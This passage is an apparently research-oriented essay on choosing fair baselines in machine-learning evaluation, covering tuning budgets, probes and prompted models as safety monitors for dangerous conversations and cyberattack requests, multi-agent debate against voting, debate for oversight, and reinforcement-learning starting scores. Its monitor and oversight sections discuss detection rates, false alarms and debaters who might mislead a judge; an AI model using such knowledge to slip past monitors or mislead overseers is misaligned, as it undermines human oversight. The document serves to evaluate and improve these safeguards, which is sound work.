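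Oliver and colleagues also gave 1,000 tuning trials to every method and to a baseline that ignored the unlabelled images. An earlier paper had reported that one method, the Π-model, cut the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 34.85% to 12.36%. In the new comparison, the Π-model cut it from 20.26% to 16.37%, so the gain shrank from 22 points to four. Tuning the baseline doesn't fully explain the smaller gain, because the network was different and the Π-model did worse than before. For another method, Mean Teacher, the published baseline was about as good as the retuned one, but the gain still fell from 8.4 points to 4.4.

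Similarly, choosing a prompt can use labels that go uncounted. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) examined claims that a language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. Researchers had often chosen the prompt by testing candidates on many other labelled examples. Perez and colleagues call this tuned few-shot learning and reserve "true few-shot learning" for cases where no other labelled examples are available.

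They tested nine models, with 82 million to 175 billion weights, on recalling 41 kinds of fact, such as a person's birthplace. For each kind they had five labelled examples and about 12 candidate prompts. They chose among the prompts by cross-validation, which holds out one example at a time and checks how well the model predicts it from the others. They also tried a related method in which the model predicts each example from the ones before it. With either method, the chosen prompt scored 5 to 7 points lower on average than the prompt that was best on held-out examples, and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one.

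Some of that gap may be a winner's curse, since Perez and colleagues seem to have picked the best prompt with the same test examples they used to score it. But they found a similar problem with ADAPET, a method that fine-tunes a model on a few examples. Its performance dropped by 2% to 10% across eight tasks when they chose its hyperparameters without held-out labels. They recommend comparing any method tuned on held-out examples with ordinary supervised learning that uses the same total number of training and validation labels.

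Tuning can still be useful when the labelled set is small. In *Tune It or Don't Use It*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021) compared eight specialised methods for learning from few images with a standard network trained with the usual loss. On most of their six datasets they allowed 50 images per class. They chose each method's settings by training on about 60% of the images and scoring on the rest, then retrained on all of them, so tuning used no extra labels. Every method got the same number of trials on a given dataset, between 100 and 250.

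The tuned baseline reached 58.2% on a version of CIFAR-10 without duplicates. Two earlier papers had reported 46.5% and 52.2% for the same network with the same number of images, on a slightly easier test set. The specialised methods from those papers scored 54.2% and 56.5% after retuning, above both published baselines but below the tuned one. On ImageNet, the baseline rose from a published 26.4% to 45.0%, while the method it had been compared with scored 36.6% after retuning. Only one specialised method, Harmonic Networks, had a higher average than the baseline across the six datasets, at 68.7% compared with 67.9%.

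The CIFAR-10 result used only about 200 images to select settings, so an accuracy of 58% has a standard error of 3.5 points. That was enough because typical default settings scored about 12 points lower than the best ones. Two hundred labels are enough to identify a terrible setting, but too few to determine which of two good methods is better by half a point. Brigato and colleagues set the training length and number of trials using preliminary runs of the baseline, which may have helped the baseline a little.

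### Monitors for high-stakes conversations

A company that runs a chatbot could flag dangerous conversations by training a probe on the chatbot's activations, prompting a language model to read each conversation, or fine-tuning a model to detect them. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compares all three methods at detecting "high-stakes" conversations, in which the text suggests that significant harm could result.

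GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, wrote and labelled about 8,000 short training texts. It also labelled the test data, which came from six existing datasets, including medical reports and social media posts. Four of these datasets had a development split, and the researchers used the 1,908 labelled examples in these splits for selection.

| | Probe | Prompted model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
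| Training labels | about 8,000 | none | about 8,000 |
| Choices made with labels | layer, probe type and training settings | one of four prompt templates per model | when to stop, and some training settings |
| Largest model used | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-3-12B |
| Operations per token | about 16,000 | 140 billion | 24 billion |

The prompted models used labels too, because McKenzie and colleagues chose each model's template by its score on the development splits. The choice of template mattered a lot, especially for the smaller models. It was imperfect because they made it with an earlier version of the datasets and didn't repeat it.

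The next table shows the average AUC on the six test datasets for probes and for the same models prompted as monitors. The paper lists two different scores for each prompted Llama model.

| Model | Probe on its activations | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.887 | 0.877 or 0.916 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.913 | 0.945 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.916 | 0.929 or 0.970 |

The two larger models did better as prompted monitors than with a probe. For the smallest model, which method did better depends on which of the two scores is right. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%.

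Among the fine-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B tended to beat the probe on AUC, while Gemma-3-12B and two models with one billion weights did worse than the probe. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that they hadn't tuned Gemma-3-12B enough. When they cut the number of examples per weight update from 256 to eight, its AUC on one dataset's development split rose from below 0.7 to around 0.9. The gain from changing this one training setting was much larger than most of the gaps between methods, so Gemma-3-12B's lower AUC is weak evidence that probes beat fine-tuning.

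GPT-4o labeled both the 8,000 training examples and the test set, which probably helped the probes and the fine-tuned models. They could learn from the examples how GPT-4o applies the term "high-stakes", while the prompted models had to apply it without that training. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 87% of a sample and with each other on 78%, so the labels aren't arbitrary, but a prompted model could still lose points for judgments that a person would accept.

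The probe's clearest advantage is that it needs only about a millionth of the computation of Llama-3.1-8B. This assumes that the company already runs Llama-3.3-70B as its chatbot, so that getting the activations takes no extra computation. The saving applies only to inference. Training a probe took up to two hours on one GPU, after the activations had been computed, and training Llama-3.1-8B took about two hours on a faster GPU.

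### Curves of score against labels

McKenzie and colleagues also trained probes on examples from the development splits, which resemble the test data much more closely than GPT-4o's texts do. A trained probe improved markedly with just 32 of these examples, and with more it outperformed prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

No other method was trained on these examples. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't try the same extra training on the fine-tuned models. They could also have put some of the examples into the prompt. The prompted models benefited from the 1,908 development labels only through the choice among four templates, which uses very little of the information in those labels. The experiment shows that a few labels from the target data are very useful to a probe, but not that a probe uses them better than a fine-tuned model would.

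Plotting each method's score against its number of labels is a better way to answer that kind of question than making a single comparison. In this invented example, the first column counts all the labels a method used, including those in its selection data.

| Labels | Probe, AUC | Fine-tuned model, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| 300 | 0.890 | 0.820 |
| 1,000 | 0.905 | 0.895 |
| 3,000 | 0.910 | 0.930 |
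| 10,000 | 0.912 | 0.945 |

A comparison using only 300 labels would favor the probe, and one using only 10,000 would favor fine-tuning. With the whole curve, readers can compare the methods at the number of labels they have, or see that fine-tuning needs nearly 1,000 labels to match what the probe does with 300. The slopes show whether more labels would be worth buying for either method.

If a paper doesn't count the labels used to select a method's settings, it puts that method at the wrong point on the curve of score against number of labels. Suppose a paper trains both methods on 300 labels but uses another 2,700 to choose the probe's layer and threshold. It would compare the probe with a fine-tuned model that scores 0.820, although someone with all 3,000 labels could fine-tune a model that scores 0.930.

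Curves like these often cross because a probe has far fewer trainable weights than a fine-tuned model. A probe on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192, or twice that with attention pooling, while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B adjusts eight billion. So the probe tends to need fewer labels, but its score may level off sooner because it can't change what the model computes.

McKenzie and colleagues plot performance against the number of synthetic training examples. The probes were more label-efficient than fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and about as efficient as a fine-tuned model with one billion weights. Llama-3.1-8B tended to beat the probes when both were trained on the full set, so it probably overtook them somewhere below 8,000 labels. The crossing point is uncertain because McKenzie and colleagues don't state it and trained Llama-3.1-8B with different settings for the curves. Among the probes, the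 simplest, which averages over all tokens, was best with little data, while those that weight the tokens needed more examples to reach their best scores.

### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has used probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 3,175 prompts, 1,969 of them attacks. The selection data were much larger, with 8,283 harmless prompts and 483 attacks.

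If we count every label, the selection data are nearly three times the size of the training data, but the labels didn't all take the same effort. Cybersecurity experts curated and labelled the attacks, whereas most of the harmless prompts probably came from ordinary traffic that nobody had to label one by one. If we count only attacks, the selection data are about a quarter of the size of the training data.

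The probes also had a large tuning budget. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe with 100 random seeds and kept the one with the lowest error on the selection data. They also tried about 2,500 probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score well. The prompt for the Gemini models got some tuning too. The researchers used one prompt from their colleagues and tried eight others without finding a significant improvement.

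The main score is a weighted average of error rates on nine test sets. The stated formula gives a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless questions about security. But the published scores match a weight of 2 instead of 5 for missed attacks. The last column shows the scores recalculated from the published error rates with the stated weights.

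| Monitor | Published error | Error with the stated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.21% | 4.1% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 2.38% | 3.9% |
| Rolling attention probe, MultiMax version | 2.50% | 3.6% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 2.53% | 4.2% |
| Rolling attention probe, selected version | 2.64% | 4.2% |
| Attention probe | 3.53% | 7.3% |
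| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 3.71% | 6.7% |
| Linear probe | 6.18% | 12.3% |

Flash has the lowest error in both columns, although Kramár and colleagues write that the MultiMax version outperforms all the language models. With the stated weights, that probe does beat Pro. They also caution that many of their results have large error bars, so the order near the top is uncertain.

The score favours the probes, because the researchers set each probe's threshold to minimise this kind of weighted error on the selection data. The prompted models output only yes or no, so they had no threshold to adjust. Pro wrongly flagged only 0.2% of ordinary prompts but missed more attacks than Flash on every test set, and an adjustable threshold might have given a better balance between the two errors. The comparison would be more equal if the model rated each prompt from 1 to 10 and the researchers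 chose the cut-off with the same selection data.

The kind of label mattered as much as the number of labels. An ordinary attention probe, trained only on short prompts, missed 88% of the attacks in very long prompts. Adding long prompts to its training data reduced this to 1.3% but made training take 22 times as much compute. The selected rolling probe missed 3.0% without any long training prompts. It averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so a short attack isn't lost among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens.

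The linear probe in the table was probably a poor baseline. On a set of public datasets, linear probes trained with the same code had a median AUC of 0.81, while the ordinary logistic regression of Kantamneni and colleagues had scored 0.94. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings tuned for much larger probes, and they used the logistic regression results as their linear baseline on those datasets. Their main comparison still uses their own linear probe, so it probably exaggerates how much the newer designs improve on a linear probe.

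The results of the Gemini comparison support using a probe when cost matters most, since the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the prompted models. They don't show whether a small model fine-tuned on the same 3,175 prompts would detect more attacks, because none of the monitors was a fine-tuned model. A company can also combine monitors. When the selected probe passed its least certain 8% of cases to Flash, the combined error was lower than for either alone, though the error bars were wide.

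## Multi-agent debate against voting at the same inference cost

In multi-agent debate, several instances of a model read one another's answers and revise their own, often over several rounds. A majority vote usually picks the final answer. The obvious baseline is self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over independent answers. The inference compute of the two methods is hard to match because each instance in a debate must also process the other instances' answers.

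### What three agents and three rounds cost

Suppose three agents debate a 100-token question for three rounds, and each answer is 300 tokens long. In the first round, each agent reads only the question. In each later round, it reads the question and all three answers from the previous round, including its own, for a total of 1,000 tokens. The debate therefore reads 3 × 100 + 6 × 1,000 = 6,300 tokens. The table compares it with nine independent samples. The fourth row assumes that generating a token costs five times as much as reading one.

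| | Debate | Nine samples |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Tokens read | 6,300 | 900 |
| Total tokens | 9,000 | 3,600 |
| Price, in units of one read token | 19,800 | 14,400 |
| Answers written one after another | 3 | 1 |

One sample uses 400 tokens in total, so the debate's 9,000 tokens would be enough for 22 samples instead of nine. At the assumed prices, the money spent on the debate would buy 12 samples.

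In a debate with *n* agents, *r* rounds, a question of *q* tokens and answers of *a* tokens, the agents read *nrq* + *n*²(*r* − 1)*a* tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of agents. Seven agents would write only 21 answers in three rounds, but they would read and write 37,800 tokens, enough for 94 samples.

The right quantity to match depends on the claim. Generated tokens are the right measure for testing whether exchanging messages helps, because both methods then write the same number of answers. Total tokens are better for someone who runs the model on their own hardware, since the model does roughly the same number of operations for every token it reads or writes. A customer who pays per token should compare bills, which depend on the provider's prices for input and output tokens and on any discount for text the provider has already processed. For a chatbot, delay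 may matter most. If an answer takes six seconds to write, the debate takes at least 18 seconds, while nine samples can run side by side and finish in about six.

### Nine votes against three debaters

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, matched the number of generated answers, as in the example. They tested 23 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 109 billion weights. Four of the five tasks had 100 questions each, and the fifth was to write biographies of 40 computer scientists. The table gives average accuracy or, for the biographies, the share of checkable claims that were correct.

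| Task | One agent | Debate, 3 agents × 3 rounds | Nine votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CSQA (common sense) | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Biographies | 54.6% | 55.6% | 64.6% |

Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on GSM8K, MMLU and CSQA. Compared with voting over nine answers, it was level on GSM8K and MMLU and 2.3 points behind on CSQA. The large gap on biographies deserves less weight because the voting score pools claims from nine biographies per person, while the debate score pools claims from only three.

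The debates generated 1.06 times as many tokens as the votes, a close match, but they used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long on a workstation with two graphics cards. Matching total tokens would have given voting about 30 samples. The published comparison therefore used the way of matching that favours debate, though the extra samples might not have helped voting much, since its gains level off.

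Ferreira and colleagues also tried teams of different models, which seem more likely to benefit from debate. Across 80 three-model teams, debate scored 1.0 point lower than voting among the same models. Debate won significantly in only one of 20 combinations of team type and task, by 2.8 points on MMLU with one kind of five-agent team, so that win could easily be luck.

### Token limits that handicapped one side

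A technical limit can affect only one of the methods even when their budgets match. Ferreira and colleagues found two such limits in their own experiments, with opposite effects.

A debate transcript grows every round, and models that write long reasoning can fill the context window, the most text a model can handle at once. Some agents had no room to answer, and the scoring program counted their empty answers as wrong. For one model with seven agents, at least 93% of the final answers were empty on three tasks. Across all the models, debate appeared to trail voting by 1.8 points. When Ferreira and colleagues reran the affected debates with a larger window, the gap shrank to 0.06 points.

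On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, debate appeared to lead voting by 3.2 points when a software error limited eight reasoning models to 4,096 tokens of thinking instead of the intended 40,960. The limit hurt the independent samples more, because they often ran out of tokens mid-derivation, while debaters could finish sooner by building on one another's answers. With the intended limit, voting was 0.6 points ahead, well within the noise.

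In the corrected GPQA runs, debate had the advantage of typically generating 60% as many tokens as voting for about the same accuracy, because agents wrote less once they had seen other answers. Someone who pays mainly for generated tokens might prefer debate there, although its prompts in the last round could exceed 100,000 tokens.

### When reading takes room away from reasoning

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, matched methods more strictly, by making reading and writing share one window of *W* tokens. A debater in a group of *n* reads the question and *n* − 1 messages of *m* tokens each, which leaves

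*g* = *W* − *q* − (*n* − 1)*m* − *c*

tokens for its own reasoning, where *c* is a small overhead. Take a window of 1,200 tokens with the question and answers from the earlier example, and ignore *c*. Three debaters have 500 tokens each, but four have only 200, too few for a 300-token answer. An independent voter has 1,100 tokens however many others there are.

They write an agent's accuracy as *p*φ(*g*), where *p* is its accuracy with unlimited room and φ(*g*) is the fraction of that accuracy it reaches with *g* tokens. Suppose that reading other answers raises *p* by Δ. Debate can then beat voting only if

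Δφ(*g*_debate) > *p*(φ(*g*_vote) − φ(*g*_debate))

Suppose *p* is 0.80 and voters reach 95% of it. If debaters reach only 85% because they have less room, reading each other's answers has to raise *p* by more than 9.4 points for debate to beat voting. If they reach 94%, a gain of just under one point is enough. Nguyen and colleagues measured Δ for four combinations of model and task and found that it was small and sometimes negative.

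They compared debate and voting in 980 settings, using five models with 3 to 12 billion weights, four tasks, and various windows and group sizes. Voting did at least as well as debate in 93% of the settings, but that figure counts even tiny differences as wins. Their paired test is more informative. It found voting significantly better in 57% of the settings and debate in 0.5%, with no clear difference in the rest. Both methods used the same number of agents, but the debaters also revised their answers once, so voting used fewer answers in total.

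The percentages depend heavily on which token limits the study included. At 1,200 tokens, voting led by 42 points, or by 14 when the settings that left debaters almost no room to reason are excluded. At 6,000 tokens, the lead was below one point. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Wunderlich and colleagues, which found that debate beat voting when each agent had its own context. The 93% that Nguyen and colleagues report is therefore good evidence about debate under a tight shared limit, but much weaker evidence about agents with plenty of context.

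### Ten agents that revise alone

Debaters also get to reconsider the question, which may help even if seeing the other answers doesn't. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested this in *The Cost of Consensus* on harder versions of GSM8K and MMLU, using ten copies of a model that answered, revised twice and then voted. Each agent saw shortened answers from the other nine in the debate condition, but only its own previous answer in the self-correction condition.

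| Model and test | Debate | Self-correction | Tokens per question, debate | Tokens per question, self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 58.8% | 61.0% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 20.7% | 48.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 39.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 60.7% | 66.7% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 62.0% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
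| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 45.0% | 47.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Self-correction scored higher than debate in all six cases and used less than half as many tokens. Nearly all the extra tokens in debate were input tokens. In the first row, they made up 15,812 of the debaters' 18,240 tokens.

The 28-point gap for Ministral on GSM-Hard is probably exaggerated because agents could write at most 350 tokens per turn. With the same limit on MMLU-Hard, 82% of Ministral's answers were unusable, so the researchers raised the limit to 1,024 tokens there but didn't change it for GSM-Hard. Every result except Qwen's on GSM-Hard comes from 100 questions run three times. The error bars treat these as 300 separate questions, which makes them too narrow, so the gaps of two or three points could be noise.

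A third condition gave each agent reasoning from unrelated problems. With Qwen on GSM-Hard, this scored 63.2%, higher than debate and self-correction, while a single answer scored 25.6%. So most of the improvement over a single answer didn't require relevant messages from other agents. Conformity may be one reason those messages didn't help, since the Qwen debaters ended up with the previous round's most common answer 73% of the time.

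### Equal limits and unequal bills

In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) allowed every method at most 960 generated tokens per question. They compared a single answer, a vote among three answers, and a seven-call debate between two agents with a moderator. MuSiQue is a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages.

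| Test and model | One answer | Three votes | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
| MuSiQue, Ministral-3-8B | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| GSM8K, Ministral-3-8B | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% |

Debate's best result is in the first row, but debate also cost much more than voting there. The three votes typically generated 26 tokens in total, and the debate generated 518. Each call also had about 2,000 tokens of passages as input. Hu and colleagues put the cost per question at $0.00133 for three votes and $0.00319 for debate. Seven votes would cost about as much as the debate, and debate's 3.4-point lead might shrink or disappear against them, but Hu and colleagues didn't test that.

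In the last row, debate beat voting by 4.6 points, but a single answer beat both. The single answer used a temperature of 0, which makes the model choose the most likely token each time. The votes used 0.7, which adds randomness, and Hu and colleagues suspect that this setting was wrong for Ministral on arithmetic. If so, debate beat a badly tuned baseline. In the third row, the comparison may have been unfair to debate, which had to spread the 960 tokens over seven calls. Each debater had only 192 tokens for its first answer, while each voter had 320.

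### When a minority has the right answer

On MuSiQue, debate helped mainly when all three votes differed. With Llama, this happened on 74 questions, and debate raised accuracy on them from 16% to 35%. It corrected 16 errors and introduced two. When at least two votes agreed, debate introduced slightly more errors than it corrected. Ministral showed the same pattern, with a smaller gain.

Holding a debate only after a three-way split beat the best fixed method by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, but neither gain was statistically significant. A fair test would compare the debate with using the same compute for about seven more votes on those questions. Extra votes should be most useful there, because three different answers leave the vote without a majority.

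Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, give a formula for when debate beats a vote over the agents' first answers. Some questions have "recoverable headroom", which means that at least one agent gives the right answer but the majority is wrong. The gain from debate is

gain = *HR* + *NI* − *VL*

where *H* is the share of questions with recoverable headroom and *R* is the share of those that debate gets right. *N* is the share on which no agent is right at first, and *I* is how often debate still finds the answer. *V* is the share on which the vote is already right, and *L* is how often debate spoils it.

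Suppose *H* is 12%, *N* is 18% and *V* is 70%. If debate corrects 40% of *H* and 5% of *N* but spoils 5% of *V*, it gains 4.8 + 0.9 − 3.5 = 2.2 points. If it spoils 10% of *V* instead, it loses 1.3 points. Debate therefore needs agents that make different mistakes and can recognise a good argument from a minority. The formula doesn't account for the compute used in later rounds, which could have produced more first answers instead.

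Zhao and colleagues also compared four-agent debates with 20 independent votes, using the same number of calls for each. With Qwen3-4B, ordinary debate averaged 74.8% and voting 71.6%. With OLMo-3-7B, the averages were 60.1% and 58.2%. Most of debate's lead with Qwen comes from one of the eight test sets, 60 questions labelled "Moral", on which debate scored 50% and voting 30%. Without that set, the average lead would be about 0.8 points. Debate averaged 68% on the same questions in five later runs, so the score seems very sensitive to the set-up. The researchers didn't repeat the voting baseline.

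They then built more varied teams by adding small random changes to a model's weights and choosing copies that solved different questions. In the five repeated runs, these teams beat ordinary debate by 1.0 to 2.0 points on average. Finding the copies took roughly 27 to 110 GPU-hours per dataset for Qwen. Matching methods by number of calls leaves out those GPU-hours, although someone who used the same team for millions of questions could spread them across all of those questions.

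### Debate that helps a judge

In debate for oversight, two models argue for different answers, and a judge, either a human or a weaker model, decides between them. The aim is to help the judge correctly answer questions it couldn't settle alone. A vote among the debaters is therefore the wrong baseline. It might be more accurate than the judge, but it can't show whether the debaters share a mistake or are all trying to mislead the judge.

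The comparison should keep the judge the same and vary the help the judge gets. Suppose a person has ten minutes to decide whether a summary of a long contract is accurate, and reading a debate takes six of them. One baseline is the same person with the contract and ten minutes but no debate. Another gives the person the same ten minutes and a single model that argues for one answer, which separates the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of hearing an expert at all. The scarce resource is the judge's time, or the number of tokens read if the judge is a model. The debaters' computation should still be counted, and the single model should get the same amount to prepare its case.

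The judge's access to information also has to match the claim. Ferreira et al. cite two 2024 studies, by Khan et al. and Kenton et al., as showing that oversight debate wins most clearly when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. In the contract example, that means the debaters can read the contract and the judge can't. A win under those conditions doesn't show that debate would help a judge who could read the contract.

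An experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives some evidence that true arguments have an advantage. They took correct and incorrect reasoning from earlier debates, removed the stated answers and matched the lengths. The correct reasoning moved models further towards the right answer in all four combinations of model and dataset. This is mildly encouraging for oversight, but the models reading the arguments were about as capable as those that wrote them, and none of the arguments were written to deceive. A weaker judge might do much worse against persuasive arguments that were.

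### Self-critique and repeated monitoring

None of these five studies tests a safety monitor, but safety methods that use extra tokens also need baselines with the same inference budget. In self-critique, a model reviews its own answer before anyone sees it. The review takes at least one extra call, so a natural baseline uses that call to generate another independent answer or to have a separate model check the first answer.

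Hu and colleagues tried a simple form of self-critique on the 127 MuSiQue questions where Llama's three votes agreed. They asked the model to give one reason its answer might be wrong and then write CHANGE or KEEP. It wrote CHANGE all 127 times, although 66 of the original answers were correct. The criticism itself may have caused this, or the prompt's wording may have pushed the model towards CHANGE. Asking for a reason the answer might be right would have helped to separate these explanations, but Hu and colleagues didn't run that test. A safety version needs a similar control, because a model that retracts every draft is useless even though it catches all the harmful ones.

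Self-revision can work better than that. On GSM-Hard, Bertalanič and Fortuna's ten Ministral agents scored 27.7% after the first round and 48.3% after each had revised its own answer twice without seeing the others' answers. This took 30 answers per question, so the comparison also needs a vote over 30 first-round answers as a baseline.

A reasoning-based safety classifier writes an explanation before it gives a verdict. Suppose it reads a 500-token conversation, then writes 300 tokens of reasoning and a one-token verdict. If generated tokens again cost five times as much as read ones, this costs about four times as much as a verdict without reasoning. The baseline could be four verdicts without reasoning from differently worded prompts, or one from a larger model at the same total price. If the classifier has to block a reply before the user sees it, the two methods should also have the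 same delay.

Sampling a monitor repeatedly can also raise its false-alarm rate. Suppose one sample flags 60% of dangerous conversations and 1% of harmless ones, and the system raises an alarm if any of five samples flags the conversation. If the samples were independent, the system would catch 99% of dangerous conversations but also flag 4.9% of harmless ones. A single-sample baseline should therefore be allowed to flag 4.9% of harmless conversations too, for example by using a lower cut-off on a danger rating.

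Samples from one monitor are not independent, because the model tends to misread the same conversation in the same way each time. Nguyen and colleagues use a standard formula to correct for this: *n* votes whose errors have correlation ρ count as *n*/(1 + ρ(*n* − 1)) independent votes. With a correlation of 0.5, five samples count as about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of samples counts as more than two. A different monitor at the same price could well add more than the four samples after the first.

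## Copied and reimplemented baselines

When Heyman and Vandeputte compared their steering method with prompting, they took the prompting scores from AxBench instead of running the prompts again. Any researcher who needs a baseline can either copy a published score or rerun the baseline method. Copying saves time and compute, and the published score often comes from people who wanted that method to do well. Researchers who rerun it usually hope that their own method will win. Both kinds of score can be wrong, but for different reasons.

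### How a copied number goes wrong

A published score depends on the evaluation as well as the method. If the new method's evaluation uses different test examples, a different prompt or a different way of extracting answers, part of the gap between the published baseline score and the new method's score comes from these differences.

Even a dataset's name can mislead readers about whether two scores are comparable. Qwen's report gives 55.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, on the 5,000 test problems of the MATH benchmark, with four worked examples in the prompt. Many later papers use MATH-500, a subset of 500 problems, usually without examples, so their scores should not be listed in the same column as Qwen's.

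The required answer format can affect scores as much as a new method does. *R³L* (2026), a paper about a training method, has models put their reasoning and final answer in separate tags, while many of the models' own technical reports use a LaTeX box for the answer. Before any training, switching from the box to the tags lowered the GSM8K scores of two Qwen2.5 models by 7.3 and 7.0 points but hardly changed those of a Llama model. Copying the Qwen models' published scores as baselines could therefore understate the training method's benefit by up to about seven points.

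In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the sampling temperature moved a model's accuracy on maths benchmarks by up to 15 points. Running the same model on five computer clusters moved its accuracy by up to 8 points on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems. Some of the difference between clusters is probably noise. A model's score on so few problems has a standard deviation of about six points from run to run, so an average of ten runs has a standard error of about 1.9. The highest and lowest of five such averages would differ by about 4.4 points even if the hardware made no difference.

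Copied timings are riskier still, because they can depend on the individual machine. In *AutoTuneBench*, Chen (2026) tuned software that serves language models to users. On one machine, the best configuration cut the time for a task from 3,608 to 3,073 milliseconds, a speed-up of 1.17×. On a second machine of the same hardware model, the speed-up was 1.005×.

### How a rerun goes wrong

Running the baseline again removes these differences but can introduce new problems, such as bugs, unsuitable default settings, and tricks left out because the original paper never mentioned them.

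Chen describes experiments in which a language model rewrote programs for graphics processors and a default limit cut off its replies at 4,096 tokens. Of 148 replies, 97.3% hit the limit, and 82 of 98 program variants were malformed. The model looked incapable of the task, and Chen found the real cause only in the log of token counts. If the model had been a baseline, readers would have seen nothing odd in the results table.

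Missing know-how is harder to find in a log, because the code can be correct and still give a poor version of the method. For example, Kramár and colleagues trained their linear probes with settings meant for much larger probes.

The best-known historical cases come from research on recommender systems. In *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019), Rendle, Zhang and Koren re-ran matrix factorisation, which predicts a film rating from the dot product of one vector for the user and one for the film. For about five years, papers had reported poor scores for this method on MovieLens 10M, a set of ten million ratings. When set up carefully, matrix factorisation beat the published result of every newer method. A weak run does the most damage when it is published, because later papers can then copy its score without making any mistake of their own.

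In 2019, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach looked at 18 neural recommenders from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Six of those often lost to simple methods such as nearest neighbours, and the seventh didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

### Starting scores in reinforcement learning

Some baselines should be nearly impossible to get wrong because there is nothing to reimplement. In reinforcement learning for maths, for example, a model tries problems, a program rewards some of its answers, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The baseline is the same model before training.

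In a 2025 essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that researchers were evaluating their baselines incorrectly. They compared the pre-training-run scores reported in seven popular papers with scores for the same models in Qwen's releases or in a study by Hochlehnert and colleagues, which Prabhu co-wrote. In most of the papers the starting scores were much lower, and in several the trained model scored below the higher figure published elsewhere for the same model before that training. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and didn't retrain or re-evaluate the models, though Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) describe the work as an attempted replication in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*.

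*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), one of the seven papers, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards and with deliberately bad ones, such as random rewards, and nearly all of them seemed to help a lot. It reported a MATH-500 score of 49.4% before training, while Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% for the same model. The table uses scores from the paper's June 2025 version. The row for a single training problem shows Shao, Li and colleagues' run of a method from another of the seven papers.

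| What training rewarded | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| The model's own most common answer | 76.5% | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| Correct answers to a single problem | 75.4% | 26.0 | 11.1 |
| Certain incorrect answers | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Answers picked at random | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Any answer in a box | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |

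The last column gives the difference between scores from two separate evaluations, which is the fault described at the start of this section. Hochlehnert and colleagues' set-up might raise the trained model's score by 15 points too, and then the original gains would be about right. Ruling that out requires measuring the model before and after training in the same improved set-up.

Shao and colleagues did something close to this when they repeated the training with other prompts. With three of the prompts, the model started at 49.4%, 55.8% and 63.2% but ended at similar scores, so a better prompt raised the starting score far more than the final one. If all three runs ended near 78.5%, the gains from correct rewards would be about 29, 23 and 15 points.

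Hochlehnert and colleagues' own table supports this. Three other versions of this model that had gone through reinforcement learning scored between 76.5% and 79.4%, which is 12 to 15 points above 64.3%. The training does seem to work, but about half of the 29-point gain came from a prompt that suited the untrained model badly.

### What the prompt changed

The scoring program looks for an answer in the expected format, so it may mark a correct answer wrong if the model states it in an ordinary sentence. Shao and colleagues report how often the program could read an answer from the untrained model with each of five prompts. The last column is the accuracy among readable answers, assuming that every unreadable one was marked wrong.

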